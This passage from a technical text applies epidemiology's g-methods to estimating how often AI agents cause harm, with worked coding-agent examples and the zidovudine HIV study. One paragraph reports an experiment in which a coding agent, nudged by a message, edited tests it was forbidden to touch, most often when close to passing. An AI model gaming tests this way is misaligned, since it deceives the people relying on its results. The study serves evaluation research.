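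The simulation has to include every step between the agent's text and the environment. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, wrote "go to garbagecan 1.", which was not an allowed command at that point. The collection software substituted its nearest match, "go to cabinet 1". A model that paired the environment's next response with the agent's original text would wrongly treat the result of going to the cabinet as the result of going to the garbage can.

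Working backwards needs no simulator. The evaluator starts at the last step and fits a model of harm given the history and the last action, then uses it to predict what would have happened if the new policy had chosen that action. These predictions become the outcomes for a regression one step earlier, and the process repeats until it reaches the first step:

$$Q_T(h,a)=\Pr(Y=1\mid H_T=h,\,A_T=a),$$

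$$V_t(h)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\,Q_t(h,a),\qquad Q_{t-1}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[V_t(H_t)\mid H_{t-1}=h,\,A_{t-1}=a\big].$$

The harm rate is the average of $V_1$ over the logged requests. In the coding example, 10,000 sessions have a direct start. Each of the 6,000 without an error gets a value of 2%, and each of the 4,000 with an error gets 12%, including those in which the old agent then acted cautiously. The average is 6.0%.

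Epidemiologists call this iterated conditional expectation, and reinforcement learning researchers call it *fitted Q evaluation*, a name that *On Instrumental Variable Regression for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation* (2021) credits to Le and colleagues in 2019. Many versions condition on a current "state" instead of the full history. This is safe only if the state contains every earlier event that matters, and the latest screen of a coding session often doesn't contain them all.

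The backward method is attractive for text-based agents. *Time After Time* (2025) notes that it requires only a sample of the new policy's next action at each logged history, with no model of the next observation. Predicting a probability of harm is also much easier than generating a believable terminal log. But the regressions depend on the policy. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which compares these methods for healthcare, notes that every candidate policy needs its own sequence of fits, which must be run one after another. A simulator of the environment, by contrast, can be reused for many candidates.

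*Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) proves that the backward regressions are equivalent to a model-based estimate when the models are linear. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that in general the two methods estimate the same quantity but their fitted models need not agree. An evaluator who can run both should do so, because a disagreement larger than sampling error means that at least one model is wrong.

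### How the models go wrong

Small errors accumulate over a long session. Suppose a simulated session has a 1% chance at each step of departing from anything the real environment would do. After two steps 98% of the simulated sessions are still realistic, but after 50 steps only 61% are. Once a session departs, the new policy reacts to invented events, and its reactions lead to more of them. Backward regression also accumulates errors, because each model is trained on the previous model's predictions and their errors carry over.

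Models also produce estimates where the log has no data. Suppose the old agent had never acted directly after an error. The log would give harm rates of 1% for cautious actions and 2% for direct actions without an error, and 4% for cautious actions after one. The fourth cell would be empty, so the g-formula could not be computed from the log alone for the always-direct agent. If a fitted model assumes that acting directly adds the same amount of risk with or without an error, it predicts 5% for the empty cell and an overall harm rate of 3.2%. If it assumes that acting directly multiplies the risk by the same factor, it predicts 8% and an overall harm rate of 4.4%. Both models fit the logged data perfectly, but both overall estimates are well below the true 6.0%. Their confidence intervals would not reveal the problem, since they reflect only the sampling error in the cells that have data.

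There is a subtler problem called the *g-null paradox*. In the example with fragile projects, the agent's actions make no difference to harm, and the g-formula gives 5.0% for both starts because two different sums come out equal:

$$0.8 \times 4.5\% + 0.2 \times 7.0\% = 0.6 \times 4.33\% + 0.4 \times 6.0\%.$$

With the full table of frequencies, two equally harmful policies automatically get the same predicted harm. With one simplified model for errors and another for harm, the models' inaccuracies would have to cancel exactly, and Robins and Wasserman showed in 1997 that standard models generally can't do this. The analyst then finds a difference between the policies where none exists. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), the probability of wrongly rejecting "no effect" approaches 1 as the study grows.

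How much this matters depends on the models. McGrath, Young and Hernán (2021), in *Revisiting the g-null paradox*, simulated datasets of 10,000 patients whose treatment had no effect on an outcome averaging 500. In the setting with a variable dose and the longest follow-up, their simplest models gave an average estimated difference of 50 between a high and a low dose, and none of the 95% confidence intervals included the true value, zero. The most flexible models reduced the bias to about −14, and 73% of the intervals included zero. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the paradox is a case of ordinary model misspecification, which can also occur when treatments do have effects, and they advise against overly simple models.

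Hernán and Robins don't worry much about the paradox in practice, presumably because the bias is small next to the random variation in a typical medical study. A developer with a million sessions has more reason to worry, because random variation almost vanishes in a log that size while the bias remains. A tiny, spurious difference between two agents can then look conclusive.

### A learned simulator for language-model agents

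AI researchers already build learned simulators, called *world models*, often to train agents. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reviews text simulators that generate practice sessions for agents. An agent trained with one of them, WebSynthesis, matched a baseline trained on a similar amount of real web data. In robotics, *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes simulators that rank or check candidate behaviours before a robot carries them out. A simulator's success in training is weak evidence that it is suitable for safety evaluation, since it can help train an agent to shop without reproducing the rare sessions that end badly.

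Liu and colleagues built ADWM specifically for off-policy evaluation. It simulates the environment, so the new agent never runs in the real one. ADWM compresses each observation into a list of 64 numbers. It generates the next list from the history and the agent's latest action, starting with random noise and refining it in 50 passes. An adapter converts the result into a form the agent's language model can read, the agent acts, and a separate component predicts the score.

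The tests used four benchmarks: HotpotQA (answering questions by searching), ScienceWorld (science tasks in a text world), ALFWorld and the shopping site WebShop. All of them measure task success, not harm. In most configurations, Liu and colleagues made five variants of one agent by replacing its actions with random ones 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. They compared ADWM's ranking of the variants with the ranking from real runs, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The last two columns below refer to the variant with no random actions.

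| Configuration | Variants | Rank correlation | 95% interval | True score | ADWM's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5 | 0.90 | 0.11 to 1.00 | 0.165 | 0.508 |
| ScienceWorld | 5 | 0.82 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.141 | 0.589 |
| ALFWorld, first agent | 5 | 0.67 | −0.91 to 1.00 | 0.153 | 0.554 |
| ALFWorld, second agent | 5 | 0.80 | 0.11 to 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.792 |
| WebShop | 5 | 0.90 | 0.11 to 1.00 | 0.073 | 0.484 |
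| HotpotQA, two agents | 10 | 0.81 | 0.23 to 1.00 | – | – |

ADWM's mean correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.10 for fitted Q evaluation and −0.61 for importance sampling, which reweights the logged sessions. Only ADWM had a positive correlation in all six configurations, which is encouraging given how different the old and new agents were.

Still, five variants make a very small test, as the intervals show. The results also varied between runs, with the correlation for the second ALFWorld agent ranging from −0.50 to 1.00 across five random seeds. The 0.80 in the table comes from averaging the estimates before computing the correlation. The task was also easy in one respect, because an agent that acts at random more often usually does worse. Liu and colleagues discovered this through their baseline, the usual version of fitted Q evaluation. Its estimates fall mechanically as the share of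 random actions rises, whatever the agent, and it scored about 0.9 in every configuration. They rightly removed this artefact before making the comparison, but the baseline's score shows that a rule with no knowledge of the agent can beat 0.82 on this test.

The 0.10 for fitted Q evaluation is also an unfair measure of the method, because at each step the baseline assumed that the new agent would take the action with the highest predicted score rather than the one it would actually choose. Liu and colleagues made this assumption because a language model doesn't provide a probability for every possible action. Sampling the agent's next action, as *Time After Time* does, would avoid the problem. Fitted Q evaluation had also outperformed competing methods in an earlier benchmark that didn't involve language models.

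The last two columns matter most for safety. ADWM's estimates are three to seven times the true scores. When the first ALFWorld agent acted entirely at random, it never succeeded in the real environment, but ADWM's estimate was 0.541. ADWM's estimates for all five variants of that agent are between 0.537 and 0.554, while the true scores range from 0 to 0.153. A simulator with similar errors in its harm estimates could rank the variants correctly and still be useless for deciding whether any of them causes harm in fewer than one session in a thousand.

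Part of the reason may be that ADWM steers each generated observation towards situations in which the new agent's later actions would be likely. In the g-formula, the next observation depends only on the history and the latest action, so this steering changes the quantity that the simulation estimates. The steering does help with ranking, since removing it cut the WebShop correlation from 0.90 to 0.30.

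Evaluators also can't rely on the usual method of choosing a model by how well it predicts data held back from training. Liu and colleagues compared versions of ADWM and found no consistent relationship between prediction error and the accuracy of the final estimates. They suggest using the simulator to rank candidate agents, then doing a small number of live runs with the best ones and those hardest to tell apart.

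## Reweighting logged sessions: inverse probability weights and marginal structural models

The g-formula requires a model of how the environment responds, which is the hardest part to model for an agent that reads web pages and terminal output. Weighting avoids this by reweighting the logged sessions so that those the new policy would produce more often than the old one count for more. Epidemiologists call this *inverse probability weighting*, and reinforcement learning researchers call it *importance sampling*. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) explained the method to epidemiologists in the same year that *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) applied it to reinforcement learning.

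### Why the environment cancels out

The probability that a policy $\pi$ produces a particular session is a product of the environment's probabilities for the observations and the policy's probabilities for the actions:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\text{session})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(o_t\mid h_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,\pi(a_t\mid h_t).$$

For the logging policy, $b$ replaces $\pi$ and the environment's probabilities stay the same, so dividing one product by the other cancels them. What remains is the *importance weight*:

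$$W=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(A_t\mid H_t)}{b(A_t\mid H_t)}.$$

The g-formula adds up the risk of harm over all possible sessions, each multiplied by its probability under the new policy. If we multiply and divide each term by the session's probability under the old policy, the sum becomes an average over sessions like those in the log:

$$R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_b[\,W\,Y\,]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_iY_i.$$

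This requires the same three assumptions as before. Here, overlap ensures that the denominator is above zero wherever the numerator is.

For the agent that always acts directly, the numerator is 1 if both logged actions were direct and 0 otherwise. Each matching session therefore gets a weight of one over the probability of its actions under the logging policy, which is why epidemiologists call the method inverse probability weighting. *Information Borrowing from Partially Compatible Trajectories for Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2025) gives the weight in this form for deterministic medical treatment rules.

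| Matching sessions | Sessions | Harms | Probability of both actions | Weight | Weighted sessions | Weighted harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 1,500 | 30 | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 8 | 12,000 | 240 |
| Error | 2,000 | 240 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 4 | 8,000 | 960 |

The harm rate is

$$\frac{30\times 8+240\times 4}{20{,}000}=6.0\%,$$

as the g-formula found. Weighting brings the share of matching sessions with an error down from 57% to the correct 40%. Robins and colleagues describe the weighted data as a pseudopopulation that contains 8 copies of one session and 4 of another. In the pseudopopulation, the recorded history no longer affects which action the agent takes. In the invented cohort of Shinozaki and Suzuki, weights between 1.6 and 16.7 likewise recover the true risks.

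The same method works for policies that react to events. For the agent that acts directly unless an error appears, the matching sessions are the 1,500 with two direct actions and no error, and the 2,000 in which a direct action led to an error and then a cautious action. Their weighted harms come to (30 × 8 + 80 × 4)/20,000 = 2.8%. If the new policy is partly random, every session may have a nonzero weight. For an agent that acts directly with probability 0.8 at each step, the weights for the eight rows of the log range from 0.11 to 5.12, and the estimated harm rate is 4.9%.

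The product must include every ratio. Software for training language models often weights each token (a word or piece of a word) only by its own ratio, because a product over a whole session varies so much. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains that this corrects the choice of action at each logged history but leaves the histories as the old policy produced them. In the coding example, weighting each session only by the ratio for its second action gives 5.0%, the same wrong answer as ordinary standardisation and for the same reason. An evaluator who borrows training code should check which weights it computes.

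### Normalised and per-decision weights

The plain weighted average is right on average for a log of any size, but a single small log can give an absurd result. If 16 sessions include three harmful ones with a weight of 8, the estimated harm rate is 24/16, or 150%. *Self-normalised* weighting prevents this by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of sessions:

$$\hat R(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i W_iY_i}{\sum_i W_i}.$$

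The result is now an ordinary weighted average, so it always stays between 0 and 100%. It is biased, but the bias shrinks as the log grows. Precup and colleagues say that this version is often more stable in practice, because an unusually large weight also increases the denominator.

How much it improves stability depends on what the evaluator counts. The standard errors below are for the always-direct agent and a log of 20,000 sessions.

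| Estimator | Counting harmful sessions | Counting harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.38 points | 1.62 points |
| Self-normalised | 0.37 points | 0.37 points |

The total weight varies by chance from one log to another. This makes little difference to the plain estimate when only 6% of the weighted sessions count, and a large difference when 94% do. The plain estimates of harmful and harmless sessions need not even add up to 100%. For rare harms, then, normalising hardly improves precision as long as harm is the outcome coded as 1. It has another advantage, though. If a recording error makes every weight too large by the same factor, normalising cancels the error. (Running the new agent 20,000 times would give a standard error of 0.17 points.)

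*Per-decision* weights multiply each harm by the ratios for only the actions that came before it. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 direct starts lose data straight away and then continue as usual. The second action can't have caused these losses, so each gets only the ratio for the first action, which is 2. Together they add 50 × 2/20,000 = 0.5% to the harm rate. Whole-session weights give the same answer on average, but they are zero for the roughly two thirds of these sessions in which the agent later acted cautiously, and 4 or 8 for the rest. The standard error of this part of the estimate is 0.13 percentage points with whole-session weights and 0.07 with per-decision weights.

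Per-decision weighting is also unbiased, but it isn't guaranteed to reduce variance when a session can contribute several outcomes. *Conditional Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Learning* (2019) proves that each term varies no more than its whole-session counterpart, but warns that correlations between the terms can outweigh this gain. An evaluator can avoid the problem by counting only the first harm in each session, so that at most one term per session is above zero. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that researchers consider the version with both per-decision and normalised weights the most practical of this family. To use it, a developer needs a log that records when each harm happened, but many logs record only whether one did.

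### How zidovudine went from harmful to protective

The best-known application of weighting is a study of zidovudine, an early HIV drug. *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine* (Hernán, Brumback and Robins, 2000) used records from the Multicenter AIDS Cohort Study, which asked men in four US areas to return for an examination every six months. The analysis followed 2,178 HIV-positive men who had neither an AIDS-defining illness nor antiretroviral treatment at the start. Over a median of 69 months, 1,296 started zidovudine and 750 died.

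| Analysis | Mortality rate ratio, zidovudine versus none | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.6 | 3.0 to 4.3 |
| Adjustment for health at the start | 2.3 | 1.9 to 2.8 |
| Marginal structural model | 0.7 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

Men on the drug died at 3.6 times the rate of the others because doctors tended to start it when a man's health was getting worse. Adjusting for health at enrollment removes only part of this difference. Two men who enrolled with the same CD4 count may have had very different counts three years later, when one of them began treatment.

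Inverse probability weighting adjusts for these later changes. A man who started zidovudine after a steep fall in his CD4 count gets a low weight, because treatment was likely given his record. A man with the same fall who remained untreated gets a high weight, because he represents the many similar men who were treated. After weighting, the treated and untreated men have similar recorded histories, and the drug appears to reduce mortality.

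Hernán and colleagues also adjusted for each man's current CD4 count and other measurements in an ordinary regression. This gave a ratio of 0.4, which makes the drug look even better but has no clear causal meaning, since earlier treatment had already changed those measurements. An evaluator would misjudge a file-recovery tool in a similar way. Agents call it when something has already gone wrong, so sessions that use it will often end badly even if it saves files.

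The weights in the study were *stabilised*. Their numerator is the probability of the man's treatment given his earlier treatment and his health at the start, written $V$ below:

$$SW=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\Pr(A_t\mid A_1,\dots,A_{t-1},V)}{\Pr(A_t\mid H_t)}.$$

Putting 1 in the numerator instead would have let a few men who received very unlikely treatment dominate the analysis. At 24 months, these unstabilised weights ranged from 1.06 to 500, while the stabilised treatment weights ranged from 0.14 to 6.67. The estimate was almost the same either way (0.76 and 0.74), but the interval was 30% wider without stabilisation.

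The change from 3.6 to 0.7 is good evidence that confounding by declining health was severe. It is weaker evidence for the exact size of the benefit, because the upper end of the interval is close to 1 and the result depends on the records containing every reason for starting treatment that also predicted death. Hernán and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption would never hold exactly.

### Fitting a marginal structural model to the coding agent

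A *marginal structural model* is a formula for the risk under each possible sequence of actions. "Marginal" means the risk is averaged over everything that might happen along the way, such as errors, and "structural" means the formula describes causes rather than associations. The zidovudine model uses a single number for the drug's effect on mortality, assuming this effect is the same in every month of treatment. Shinozaki and Suzuki warn against confusing such a model with the weights used to fit it. The model simplifies the answer, while the weights correct for confounding, and either one can be wrong even if the other is right.

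The coding agent has only four sequences, so their risks are easy to compute by weighting. A natural simplification, modelled on the cumulative drug dose in Robins and colleagues, is that risk depends only on the number of direct actions:

$$\Pr(Y^{a_1,a_2}=1)=\beta_0+\beta_1(a_1+a_2).$$

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Actual risk | Count-only model, plain weights | Count-only model, stabilised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
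| Cautious | Cautious | 1.6% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Direct | Cautious | 2.2% | 3.45% | 3.28% |
| Cautious | Direct | 4.0% | 3.45% | 3.28% |
| Direct | Direct | 6.0% | 5.65% | 5.31% |

The model is wrong because it matters which action is direct. A developer who could take only one cautious step would conclude from the model that either step would do, but putting the caution at step 2 almost halves the risk. Giving each step its own effect is still not enough. A direct start adds 0.6 points if the second action is cautious and 2.0 if it is direct, because direct starts cause errors and errors are much more dangerous before a direct action. A formula that includes this interaction is exact, but it needs four coefficients to describe four risks, so it no longer simplifies anything.

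The difference between the last two columns is also a warning sign that the model is wrong. If it were right, plain and stabilised weights would give the same results, apart from chance. The results differ here because each set of weights makes the model fit some sequences better at the expense of others. Shinozaki and Suzuki list a comparison of this kind among the recommended checks.

The model must be simplified as sessions get longer, since two possible actions at each of 50 steps make about $10^{15}$ sequences. The simplified model pools data across sequences, and stabilised weights reduce the variation in its estimates. If the evaluator instead estimates each sequence separately, stabilising multiplies all of a sequence's weights by the same number, so it has no effect once the weights are normalised.

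A developer might want a marginal structural model when choosing an agent's permissions. Suppose the agent's access changed during logged sessions, from reading files to editing copies to editing live data. The model could summarise how the harm rate rises with the number of steps that have live access, including numbers that few sessions had. It can also give separate curves for personal scripts and company databases, because the type of task is set before the session starts. Robins and colleagues show that it can't separate curves this way by variables that arise later, such as whether an error has appeared.

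A developer who wants to judge one new agent doesn't need the extra formula. The weighted average in the first part of this section already gives that agent's harm rate, and a model for other sequences can only add error. Most new agents also react to what they see, and Hernán and colleagues concede that marginal structural models are much less useful for treatment plans that similarly adapt to a patient's progress. Versions exist for such plans, but Shinozaki and Suzuki caution that stabilised weights are not always valid in them.

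### Estimated and recorded propensities

Doctors don't record the probability with which they prescribed a drug, so epidemiologists have to estimate it, usually with a logistic regression on the patient's recorded history. A mistake in this regression can be serious even when it includes every confounder. Shinozaki and Suzuki show this with an invented cohort, leaving a single interaction term out of the regression. Among people untreated at the first visit, treatment at the second visit lowers risk from 66% to 62%, but with the faulty weights it appears to raise risk from 62.5% to 63.9%.

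*Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) shows that the bias from wrong propensities can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, if every propensity in a 50-step session is 1% too low, the session's weight is about 65% too high.

An AI developer can save the true probabilities instead of estimating them. A language model draws each token at random from probabilities the software just computed, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

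*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) found that propensities estimated from the same log often give a more accurate final result than the true ones. If an agent that acts directly half the time on average happened to do so in 52% of the logged sessions, dividing by 0.52 instead of 0.5 corrects for that chance difference. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) proves that estimating the propensities reduces variance in large samples but increases bias in small ones.

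When harms are rare, using estimated propensities instead of the true ones improves precision only slightly. In the coding example, it reduces the plain estimator's standard error from 0.377 to 0.366 points. An agent that reads free text also rarely sees the same history twice, so its propensities would be hard to estimate well, and it is better to record the true ones.

### What to save when the agent acts

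A saved probability is useful only if it comes from the policy that chose the action. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists the ways in which recorded and actual probabilities differ during training. Most of them apply equally to logs used for evaluation.

| What to save | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Each token's probability after all sampling settings | The raw probability describes a different policy |
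| The identity of each token | Splitting the saved text into tokens again can give a different sequence |
| The exact model version and the software that ran it | Nobody can tell which policy acted |
| Both the agent's text and the action carried out | The probability may belong to an action that never happened |
| Every session, whatever its result | Dropping failures makes the log depend on the outcome |

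Sampling settings can greatly change the weights. Many systems use top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.9, a token with a raw probability of 0.45 is drawn with probability 0.5. Using the logging policy's raw probabilities for 20 such tokens makes the weight about eight times too large.

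Recomputing the probabilities later is a poor substitute for saving them. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that two programs can load the same model and still assign different probabilities to the same token, because they round numbers and order their calculations differently. The differences are usually small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that they reached 1.0, the maximum possible, for some tokens. Small errors also accumulate. If they are independent and typically 1% per token, the weight of a 5,000-token session will typically be wrong by a factor of about two. The evaluator has to compute the new policy's probabilities afterward, and should do so with the software and settings that the new agent will use.

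Agents that reason in writing before they act create a different problem. Once an agent has written that it will overwrite the file, the command to do so has a probability close to 1, even if the agent reaches that decision in only a quarter of such situations. If the coding agent's log recorded these probabilities as propensities, every matching session would get a weight of about 1. The plain estimate would be 270/20,000, or 1.35%, and the self-normalised estimate would be the earlier 7.7%. To avoid this, the evaluator can treat the reasoning as part of the action and include its tokens in both products. The evaluator can also catch the mistake by averaging the weights. The average should be about 1 when the propensities are correct and overlap is good, but here it is 0.175.

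Treating all the text as the action is valid but inefficient, because wording that doesn't affect the outcome still changes the weights. Suppose the old agent writes a command in one style 90% of the time and in another 10% of the time, and the new agent does the reverse. The weights are then 1/9 and 9, although both agents run the same command equally often. If wording has no later effect, the evaluator can use the command's total probability over all wordings, and both weights become 1. The exact total is rarely available. In Liu and colleagues' household simulation, the collection software could turn many strings into one command. Adding up their probabilities was infeasible, so they scored only the text of the command. If the old model is still available, an evaluator could instead estimate the total by rerunning the old agent many times from a logged history and counting how often it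 issues each command.

This affects how much we can learn from the poor performance of importance sampling in Liu and colleagues' comparison. They used approximate probabilities for commands and collected their logs with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely token. Each logged response therefore had a true propensity of 1, whatever probability the model had assigned to it. Their comparison tests weighting on a log that wasn't designed for it, so it is much weaker evidence about weighting with properly recorded propensities.

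Logs that cover several months usually contain several versions of the agent. *FlashREINFORCE* gives each session the propensities of the version that produced it, and evaluators can do the same. If chance decided which version handled each session, they can also use the probability of the session's actions under the whole mixture, which gives less extreme weights. The averaging has to come after the multiplication, however. Suppose half the sessions come from a version that acts directly 10% of the time at each step and half from one that does so 90% of the time. Two direct actions then have a probability of

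$$\tfrac12(0.1\times0.1)+\tfrac12(0.9\times0.9)=0.41.$$

Averaging the versions at each step and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which would make both the weights and the plain estimate of the harm rate 64% too high. If the developer gave the newer version to particular customers, the mixture probability must account for the customer, and it is safer to use each version's own propensities. Either way, every session in the log needs a version label.

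## Measuring single changed actions and combining models with weights

The g-formula and weighting both give a harm rate of 6.0% for the always-direct coding agent. A developer will want to know which of the agent's actions cause the harm, because changing one of them may be enough. *G-estimation*, the third g-method, measures the effects of single actions.

### The effect of one action

Choose a reference action, here the cautious one. The *blip* of a direct action is the risk it adds, compared with a cautious action at the same step, if the agent acts cautiously at every later step. Write $Y_t(a)$ for the outcome of a session that keeps its logged history up to step $t$, takes action $a$ there and takes only cautious actions afterwards. The blip is then

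$$\gamma_t(h)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y_t(1)-Y_t(0)\mid H_t=h\,\big].$$

A *structural nested model* is a formula for the blip at each step, given the history. Vansteelandt and Joffe (2014), in *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation*, credit Robins with the models and the method for fitting them.

In the coding example, nothing follows the second action, so we can calculate its blips directly from the log. Acting directly adds 1 percentage point when there is no error (2% against 1%) and 8 points when there is one (12% against 4%). The first action's blip is 0.6 points, the effect already found for a direct start followed by caution. A direct start adds 2.0 points if a direct action follows instead, so a blip is hard to interpret unless we know what follows the action.

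### Finding a blip by removing it

To find a blip, the evaluator proposes a value, subtracts it from the outcome of every session that acted directly, and checks whether the action still predicts what remains. Under sequential exchangeability, sessions with the same history would all have had the same average risk if they had all acted cautiously. The correct value therefore leaves a remainder that is unrelated to the action. Take the 4,000 sessions with a direct start and an error:

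| Proposed blip | Remainder, cautious second action | Remainder, direct second action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4% | 12% |
| 5 points | 4% | 7% |
| 8 points | 4% | 4% |
| 10 points | 4% | 2% |

Only 8 points makes the two groups equal.

The evaluator then moves back to the first action. The cautious starts led to 260 harms. The evaluator subtracts 0.01 harms (1 percentage point) for each of their 2,000 direct second actions without an error and 0.08 for each of the 1,000 with an error, which leaves 160 harms, or 1.6%. The direct starts led to 395 harms, and subtracting the same amounts per action leaves 220, or 2.2%. The difference of 0.6 percentage points is the first blip.

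Real logs have too many histories for a table, so Hernán and Robins fit a regression that predicts each action from the history and the remainder, and choose the blip for which the remainder doesn't help predict the action. This requires a model of the propensities, unless the developer saved them, but not a model of the environment. It also avoids the g-null paradox, because if no action affects harm, every blip is zero, and any sensible blip formula can equal zero.

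When actions do have effects, the formula has to describe them correctly, as *Valid post-selection inference for penalized G-estimation* (2025) states. If an evaluator assumes that a direct second action adds the same risk with or without an error, G-estimation estimates the added risk at about 3.5 points, which is wrong in both situations and less than half the true effect after an error.

### Blips and advantages

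Reinforcement learning has a similar quantity, the *advantage function*:

$$A^{\pi}(h,a)=Q^{\pi}(h,a)-V^{\pi}(h).$$

The advantage compares an action with the average result of letting policy $\pi$ choose at that point, with $\pi$ also making all the later choices. A blip compares the action with a fixed reference action, which is also used for all the later choices. After an error, the old coding agent acts directly half the time and has an average risk of 8%. A direct action there has a blip of 8 points but an advantage of 4, where positive means more harm. For the always-direct agent, a direct action has an advantage of zero everywhere, so an evaluator who looked only at the advantages of this agent's own actions would find nothing wrong with them.

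*Inference on Optimal Dynamic Policies via Softmax Approximation* (2023) calls g-estimation closely related to advantage learning. Researchers also define blips using other choices of later actions. *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways* (2018) uses the best available later actions, which doesn't change the blips in the coding example because caution is always safest there. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation* (2020) lets the target policy choose the later actions, so the evaluator can turn blips into a harm rate by subtracting the blip of each logged action and adding the blip of the action that the target policy would have taken.

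The calculation for the always-direct agent starts with the 655 logged harms. Changing the 10,500 cautious second actions without an error to direct ones adds 105 harms, and changing the 3,000 after an error adds 240, bringing the total to 1,000. Changing the 10,000 cautious first actions adds another 200 harms, because each change raises the risk of harm by 2.0 percentage points now that a direct action follows. The total is 1,200 harms in 20,000 sessions, or 6.0%. Evaluating a new agent with different later behaviour would require new first-step blips.

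### Finding the actions that drive harm

A developer can use blips to find where a safeguard would help most. The always-direct agent encounters an error in 40% of sessions, and acting directly after the error raises the harm rate in those sessions by 8 percentage points. Requiring caution after errors would therefore reduce the overall harm rate by 3.2 points, from 6.0% to 2.8%. Requiring caution at the second step when there was no error would affect more sessions but reduce the overall rate by only 0.6 points.

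Sawarni and colleagues estimated effects of this kind for real agents. In one experiment, a Qwen3.5 Flash agent worked on coding problems, some with contradictory tests. After each of its first five failed submissions, it randomly received either a neutral note or a message encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules prohibited. When at least 80% of tests were passing, the message encouraging edits raised the rate of detected violations by 5.7 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 9.2). When fewer than half were passing, the increase was 0.3 points (−1.7 to 2.2). The agent was apparently more likely to cheat in response to the message when it was close to finishing. The effect also seemed to grow as attempts ran out, from 3.3 points after the first failure to 9.4 after the fifth, but the intervals for those two estimates overlap.

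They also tested whether blips can predict the effect of a whole policy. They first used 2,280 customer-service sessions, in which a stronger model reviewed randomly chosen tool calls, to estimate the benefit of nine review policies, such as reviewing every request for order details. They then ran each policy in 456 fresh sessions to measure its benefit directly. The blip-based and direct intervals overlapped for all nine policies, and the direct estimate fell inside the blip-based interval for eight. This is encouraging, but wide intervals can overlap even when the estimates are far apart.

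An evaluator who searches many actions for the most dangerous will find some that look dangerous only by chance. Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 groups of tool calls on a simulated phone. Reviewing calls to a tool that builds timestamps raised the agent's score by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6), while the estimate for the tool's whole category was only 1.8 (−0.2 to 3.8). But with 49 groups, two or three such intervals would exclude zero even if review never helped. They recommend confirming promising targets in a separate randomised trial.

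In these experiments, the researchers controlled a choice between two actions. Ordinary AI logs seldom contain such a choice, which is probably the main reason g-estimation is rarely used on them. An agent can write almost any command, so someone must sort its actions into a few categories and choose one as the reference, and a category such as "cautious" may not mean the same thing at every step. The blip formula also needs a numerical summary of the text history, which Sawarni and colleagues designed by hand. G-estimation is uncommon even in medicine, which Vansteelandt and Joffe attribute largely to a lack of ready-made software. A developer who only needs a new agent's overall harm rate can estimate it with simpler methods.

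### Using weights to correct a model

An outcome model gives stable estimates of the overall rate that may be wrong on average, while weights based on correct propensities give noisy estimates that are right on average. A *doubly robust* estimator starts with the model's estimate and uses the weights to correct it.

Consider a single decision. Let $\hat Q(h,a)$ be any prediction of risk, good or bad. Adding and subtracting it gives

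$$R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat Q(H,A)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[Y-\hat Q(H,A)\big].$$

The first term is the model's answer, which we can compute for any policy. The second is the model's average error under the new policy, which we can estimate by weighting its errors in the log:

$$\hat R(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat V(H_i)+\frac{\pi(A_i\mid H_i)}{b(A_i\mid H_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat Q(H_i,A_i)\big)\right],\qquad \hat V(h)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid h)\,\hat Q(h,a).$$

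For the same 4,000 sessions with a direct start and an error, suppose a model predicts a 7% risk of harm from a direct second action when the true risk is 12%. In the 2,000 sessions where the second action was direct, the model predicts 140 harms, but 240 occurred. Each of these sessions has a weight of 2, so the correction adds 2 × 100/4,000, or 5 percentage points, to the model's 7%, giving an estimate of 12%. The next table shows what happens when the model, the propensity or both are wrong.

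| Predicted risk | Propensity used | Model alone | Weights alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (wrong) | 0.5 (right) | 7% | 12% | 12% |
| 12% (right) | 0.4 (wrong) | 12% | 15% | 12% |
| 7% (wrong) | 0.4 (wrong) | 7% | 15% | 13.25% |
| 7% (wrong) | 0.05 (wrong) | 7% | 120% | 57% |

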